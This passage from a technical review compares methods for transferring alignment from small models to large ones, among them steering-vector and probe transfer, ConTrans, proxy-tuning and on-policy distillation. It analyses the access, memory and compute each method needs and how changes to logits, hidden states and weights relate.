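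Probes, which are directions for reading a concept, transferred between models more reliably than steering vectors. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance at telling true answers from false ones or positive reviews from negative ones. This measure somewhat overstates how well the probes transferred, because the native probes were already close to perfect. On a scale that corrects for this, probes still transferred better than steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons.

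*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 56 transfers of single-word directions between base models of similar size but different families. A word's direction is the change in hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to write that word, either immediately or later in the text. Murphy and Brostow fitted each map between models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

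Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". The researchers therefore compared the transferred and native vectors by their effects on about 2,500 other words. In the middle layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.85 with ridge regression and 0.78 with a pure rotation. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched words, the correlation disappeared. This is good evidence that a linear map can preserve what a direction means, although a correlation doesn't show how strong the transferred effect is. Single words may also be easier to transfer than honesty, because the word itself is an output that both models share.

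Rotation did better than ordinary linear regression in *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which translated concept vectors from a Gemma model into a Llama model. The rotated vectors kept much of the effect of the Llama model's own vectors, while regression gave weaker and less consistent improvements over random steering. Neither method is clearly better in general. Regression shrinks the directions it can't predict well, and whether this removes noise or damages the concept probably depends on the data.

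The two larger cross-family studies used models of roughly equal size, and the PRISM study went from an 8B model to a 70B model within one family. These results therefore don't show whether a small model can steer a much larger one from another family.

### What a good linear fit proves

If a map predicts the large model's hidden states well, the two models' states are linearly related on the texts used for the fit. It doesn't follow that the map translates any particular direction correctly. Suppose the ideal map is A\* and the fitted one is A, with error E = A − A\*. Apart from noise that no linear map could predict, the average squared error is

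λ₁‖E u₁‖² + λ₂‖E u₂‖² + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the principal components of the small model's states, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along them. Each mistake counts in proportion to how much the states vary in that direction.

Suppose two directions have variances of 99 and 1, and the ideal map preserves lengths. A fitted map that translates the first direction perfectly and sends the second to zero explains 99% of the variance, but it erases a concept vector along the second direction. In practice a little noise would remain, and rescaling the vector to length 1 would amplify that noise into a full-strength push in an arbitrary direction.

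Ridge regression makes this more likely. In the same example, a penalty of 1 shrinks the first direction by 1% and the second by half. Keeping only some of the principal components removes the others entirely. Even before the regression, the 256 components in the PRISM experiments retained only 24% to 59% of the squared length of the small models' directions.

Correlations in the texts used to fit the map can also leave it undetermined, however many texts there are. If the honest statements in those texts are always formal, maps that fit equally well can send a vector that changes honesty but not formality to different places.

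How well a map fits also depends on the text. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A score on neutral text can therefore overstate how well a map fits text about the concept of interest.

A poor fit doesn't rule out a useful transfer either. In the PRISM study, the Llama map had an error of about 60% of the variance on harmless requests held back from the fit, compared with about 25% for the Ministral map. The Llama transfer still reduced unsafe calls more. The quality of the fit was evidently a poor guide to the effect on behaviour, though this doesn't mean that a worse fit is better, because Llama 70B also made more unsafe calls to begin with.

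Even a perfect translation would only be as good as the original direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions within the same model, at equal side effects, and found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the average difference. For sentiment, another direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the average difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they built and tested the directions on matching texts. A model's native vector is therefore not an upper limit on how well it can be steered, which may help explain why transferred vectors beat native ones in Llama 70B and in several of the ConTrans tests.

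## Where each method acts, what it needs and what it costs

A developer with a small tuned model and a large untuned one could in principle combine them in most of the ways described so far. Some will be impossible if the large model's owner releases only its text output, and others will be too expensive. In the table, "access" means access to the strong model, and the last column gives the extra computation per token once everything is set up.

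| Method | What passes to the strong model | Where it enters | Access | What the models must share | One-off cost | Extra cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels | Predicted answers | Training target | Weights | The task | Labelling, then fine-tuning | None |
| Superfiltering | A choice of examples | Training data | Weights | Nothing internal | Minutes of filtering, then fine-tuning | None |
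| Weak solutions | Text | Training data | Weights | Nothing internal | Writing the text, then fine-tuning | None |
| Direct-OPD, W2S-OPD | Logit difference | Training target | Weights | Vocabulary | A small pair, then hours of training | None |
| ExPO | Weight difference | Weights | Weights of two checkpoints | Architecture and ancestor | Subtraction and a search for α | None |
| Proxy-tuning | Logit difference | Logits | Logits at every step | Vocabulary | A small tuned model | Two small models |
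| Weak-to-Strong Search | Scores for passages | Choice between drafts | Text, with control of its opening | Nothing internal | A small tuned model | Many discarded drafts |
| Aligner | Corrected text | Finished answer | Text | Nothing internal | A small corrector | The small model reads and rewrites |
| ConTrans | One vector per layer | Residual stream | Hidden states | Texts run through both | An aligned small model, then a least-squares fit | One addition per layer |

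### Access

Anyone with a model's weights can also read its logits and change its hidden states, but someone who sees only its text output can do neither. Some companies fine-tune a model on examples that a customer uploads, which is enough for methods that train on weak labels or written solutions. Training on a logit difference needs a custom loss, so these services usually can't be used for it.

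ConTrans writes into the large model's hidden states, which only someone who runs the model can do, and that person could normally train it too, given enough hardware. At 2 bytes per weight, a 70B model takes up 140 GB of memory when it runs. Training all its weights usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 GB, because the optimiser also stores gradients and running averages. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B and 13B models on four A100s with 80 GB each, but used a 256-chip TPU system for the 70B model. ConTrans and proxy-tuning are therefore most useful to people who can run a large model but can't train it. Training a small add-on instead of all the weights needs less memory, which makes that group smaller.

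Proxy-tuning requires the models to share a vocabulary. Developers often publish a closed model's tokenizer, which makes this requirement easier to meet. The three models can be given different prompts. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the small chat model received each question in its own chat format. On TruthfulQA, it also received an instruction not to share false information that the two base models did not get. The logit difference therefore included the effects of both the instruction and the tuning.

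### Computation and speed

Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a 70B model needs about 140 billion. Proxy-tuning runs two 7B models alongside it, which together need 28 billion and so add 20% to the computation. The same pair would add 108% for a 13B model and 8% for the 180B Falcon model that Mitchell and colleagues used.

Based on operation counts, proxy-tuning should take 2.1 times as long as a directly tuned model at 13B and 1.2 times as long at 70B, but Liu and colleagues measured ratios of 2.4 and 1.5. A 512-token answer from the 70B model took 88 seconds with guidance and 56 without. The speeds that Mitchell and colleagues measured at 70B also give a ratio of about 1.5.

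One likely reason is that a model runs its layers one after another, and even a small layer takes some time. Two 7B models have 64 layers in total, while the 13B model has 40 and the 70B has 80. If every layer took equally long, guidance would multiply the time by 2.6 at 13B and 1.8 at 70B. All the measurements fall between these figures and the ones based on operations.

Computation and time also differ in speculative decoding, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. It saves time because the hardware spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and one fetch can serve a whole block of tokens. It doesn't reduce operations because the large model checks some tokens that are then discarded. In the tests by Mitchell and colleagues, speed on the Reddit questions peaked with blocks of 8 tokens and was about 6% lower with blocks of 16, presumably because longer blocks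 waste more work.

Correcting a finished answer with a 7B Aligner takes about as many operations as proxy-tuning, because the small model reads each token of the original and writes about as many new ones. But the reader sees none of the corrected version until the original is finished, whereas a proxy-tuned model can show its answer as it writes. At the speeds that Mitchell and colleagues measured for Llama 2, the 70B model takes 32 seconds to write a 300-token answer, and a 7B model takes another 11 to rewrite it.

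Weak-to-Strong Search needs much more computation. With four drafts and four continuations of each, it takes about 19 times as much as an ordinary answer, because the large model writes 16 tokens for every one kept and the two small models have to score all of them. But the large model can write the 16 continuations in parallel.

ConTrans adds negligible computation per token. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so adding a vector at every layer takes about 655,000 additions per token, less than 1/200,000 of the model's other computation.

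### Memory

The two 7B models take up 28 GB, which is 20% of what a 70B model needs and more than a 13B model's 26 GB. When Mitchell and colleagues guided a small Falcon model with a large pair, they had to store the weights at lower precision, because two 180B models take up 720 GB at 2 bytes per weight and eight 80 GB A100s hold only 640 GB. Guiding the large model with a small pair takes only 388 GB at 2 bytes per weight.

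Proxy-tuning also needs memory for the key-value cache, a record of earlier tokens that each model keeps while it writes so that it doesn't have to process them again. Llama 2 7B stores about 0.52 MB per token, while Llama 2 70B stores only 0.33 MB because its attention heads share their records. The two small models therefore need about three times as much cache as the large model they guide. For 100 simultaneous conversations of 2,000 tokens each, the pair needs 210 GB and the 70B model needs 66 GB. For a company that serves many users at once, proxy-tuning would be considerably more expensive than one would expect from the 20%, which counts only weights.

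The concept vectors for all 80 layers take up 1.3 MB and need no cache. The small models can be deleted once the vectors are ready.

### Paying once

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running it. Suppose a developer can either train a 70B model on 10 million tokens of text from a small model or proxy-tune it with a pair of 7B models, which adds 28 billion operations for every token generated. Training takes less computation overall once the model has generated more than 150 million tokens, or half a million answers of 300 tokens. For a 13B model, the threshold is only 28 million tokens, because training takes fewer operations and the pair adds the same number.

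On-policy distillation takes more one-off compute because the 70B student must also generate the text, and a frozen copy of it and the two small models must process that text. For 10 million tokens, this raises the break-even point to about 260 million. These estimates leave out the compute for tuning the small model, which is the same for both options.

Operation counts are again a poor guide to running time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, an 8B student learned from a pair of 4B models. By the same rules, generating the answers should account for only a sixth of the operations, but it took most of the time in each training step because the student generates one token at a time, while the other models can process a whole answer at once.

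Moving the logits between processors can also be a problem. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the full set of logits for one answer of 16,384 tokens contains 2.5 billion numbers, or about 5 GB. The method sends only the 32 most likely tokens at each position, and their probabilities take up about 1 MB.

Fitting the ConTrans map takes little computation by comparison. If the 2,000 texts average 30 tokens, running them through a 7B and a 70B model takes as much computation as generating 66,000 tokens with the 70B model. Extracting the vector only requires running a few hundred more texts through the small model.

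Almost every method also has a strength setting, and finding a good value can take more compute than the transfer itself. Dong and colleagues had the steered model answer ten extra prompts per social group for each strength α they tried.

Feng and colleagues explain that when the signal is a log ratio, the right strength is hard to know in advance because the ratio equals the small model's reward divided by the penalty β from its own training, and neither number can be determined from the two checkpoints. A score of 1 might be large for one pair and small for another. Direct-OPD therefore adjusts its penalty weight by 1% at a time during training, within a range of 0.5 to 2.5. The weight rises when the small pair's average score on the student's text is positive and falls when it is negative.

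### Adding a second behaviour

The methods differ even more in the computation they need when a developer wants to change two behaviors at once. Proxy-tuning a 70B model for both helpfulness and harmlessness takes two tuned small models and one untuned one, which adds 30% to the large model's computation.

Two concept vectors for the same layer can be added together beforehand, so applying both takes no more computation than applying one. Dong and colleagues list combining concepts as an open question, but they did try honesty and fairness together on Llama 2. Compared with using each vector alone, truthfulness fell by 0.5 points at 13B and 1.4 at 70B, and toxic replies rose by about 3 and 2 points, respectively. The interference was small, but the result covers only one pair of concepts.

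Training can also combine sources. In one run, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* used a maths pair for maths problems and a coding pair for coding problems. The student did about as well on each subject as students trained on that subject alone. After training, it takes the usual amount of compute to run.

### How changes to logits, hidden states and weights are related

The relation between these places can be worked out from the methods' formulas. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result.

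Start with the last layer. Leaving aside the rescaling before the output, a model multiplies its final hidden state h by a matrix W to get its logits. If a developer adds a fixed vector v with strength α, the logits become

(h + α·v)W = hW + α·vW

The last term doesn't contain h, so it is the same in every context. If it is 0 for token A and 2 for token B, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of 7.4 at every position, whether or not B fits there.

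In proxy-tuning, the small models recompute the logit difference for each token from the text so far, so it is not fixed in this way. It can raise the score of "There" at the start of an answer to a misleading question without raising it in the middle of a sentence.

A real model divides the final hidden state by its overall size before computing the logits. This scales the shift and the original logits by the same factor, which varies with context. The shift still favours the same tokens in the same proportions.

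Adding a vector at the last layer amounts to changing the logits, but such vectors can produce only a small part of all possible logit changes, because Llama 2 70B's hidden states have 8,192 numbers while its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Proxy-tuning can make changes that no vector added there could reproduce exactly, even if a new vector were chosen for each token.

A vector added earlier behaves differently. The residual stream carries it to the end, but later layers also respond to it:

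change in final hidden state = α·v + (changes in what the later layers add)

The first part is fixed, and the second depends on the text. Suppose s measures how far the hidden state points in the vector's direction, and a later layer adds max(0, s − 2) to the logit of a refusal. The vector raises s by 1.5 in three different contexts:

| s before → after | Layer's contribution before → after | Change |
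|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 → 4.5 | 1 → 2.5 | 1.5 |

The same vector does not affect refusal in the first context but affects it considerably in the third. Attention complicates this further because the model computes the states of later tokens partly from the altered states of earlier ones.

The effects of an early concept vector and a logit difference can both vary with context. The concept vector's effect varies because of the large model's own layers, while the logit difference varies because of how the small pair processes the text. If the small models misinterpret a question, their logit difference may push the answer in the wrong direction. A concept vector contains no information about the particular question, so it can't pass on that error or provide guidance specific to the question.

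A developer can also build a fixed steering vector into the weights. Many neural networks add a constant, called a bias, to the output of each layer. If steering adds α·v at every token, adding α·v to the bias once gives exactly the same outputs. Llama's layers have no bias, but adding one at each layer of the 70B model increases the number of weights by only about 0.001%. The result is an ordinary checkpoint that runs without special access to hidden states. This doesn't work if the software switches the vector on and off or applies it only to some tokens.

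Conversely, a change in the weights is a way of adding vectors to hidden states. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix M, and training changes M by ΔM, the output becomes

x(M + ΔM) = xM + xΔM

The last term is a vector that depends on the input. In a rank-one weight change, the simplest kind, only the vector's strength varies and its direction stays the same. Ordinary fine-tuning can vary both. A steering vector is the most restricted case, with both direction and strength fixed. For the same input, ExPO multiplies the vector that preference training added by 1 + α.

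Training can also build the logit difference into a model's weights, but only approximately. With α set to 1, W2S-OPD trains the student towards the same formula that proxy-tuning applies during generation.

"External" and "internal" are therefore useful labels for where a signal enters, but they don't describe different kinds of change, because even a vector added inside the model affects the answer only by changing the logits.

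Classifying methods by where they act can also obscure what could have been measured. ConTrans reports no perplexity for proxy-tuning, on the grounds that it operates during decoding. But proxy-tuning's formula assigns a probability to every next token in any text, so running its three models on the web samples would have given a perplexity. W2S-OPD does the same computation on existing text. Without that figure, the ConTrans experiments can't show whether ConTrans or proxy-tuning does more damage to ordinary language modelling.

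### Does external supervision still require alignment training?

Dong and colleagues claim that external supervision still requires alignment training, while their own method adds no significant overhead. The strong model does need such training with weak labels, filtered data and written solutions, but not with proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning or Weak-to-Strong Search.

ExPO involves no further training, but it starts from a large model that has already been tuned. A developer who has only a large base model would have to tune it first, a step that ConTrans and proxy-tuning avoid.

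If the claim also covers the small model, it applies to ConTrans too. In the main comparison with proxy-tuning, both methods started from an aligned 7B model, its base version and a large base model, so aligning the 7B model took the same resources for either method.

ConTrans can do without the aligned model, but it then loses much of its effect. These are the TruthfulQA scores of the 13B base models with honesty vectors from the two kinds of 7B model:

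| 13B model | Untuned | Vector from 7B base | Vector from 7B aligned | Share of the gain without alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 36.5 | 39% |
| Code Llama | 17.3 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 63% |
| Llama 1 | 19.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 53% |

About half the gain in truthfulness therefore came without alignment training in either model.

The claim about compute holds up better for running the finished model, because ConTrans, unlike proxy-tuning, no longer needs the small models. ConTrans has no such advantage over methods that train the large model or edit its weights, since those also leave a single model that runs at its normal speed.
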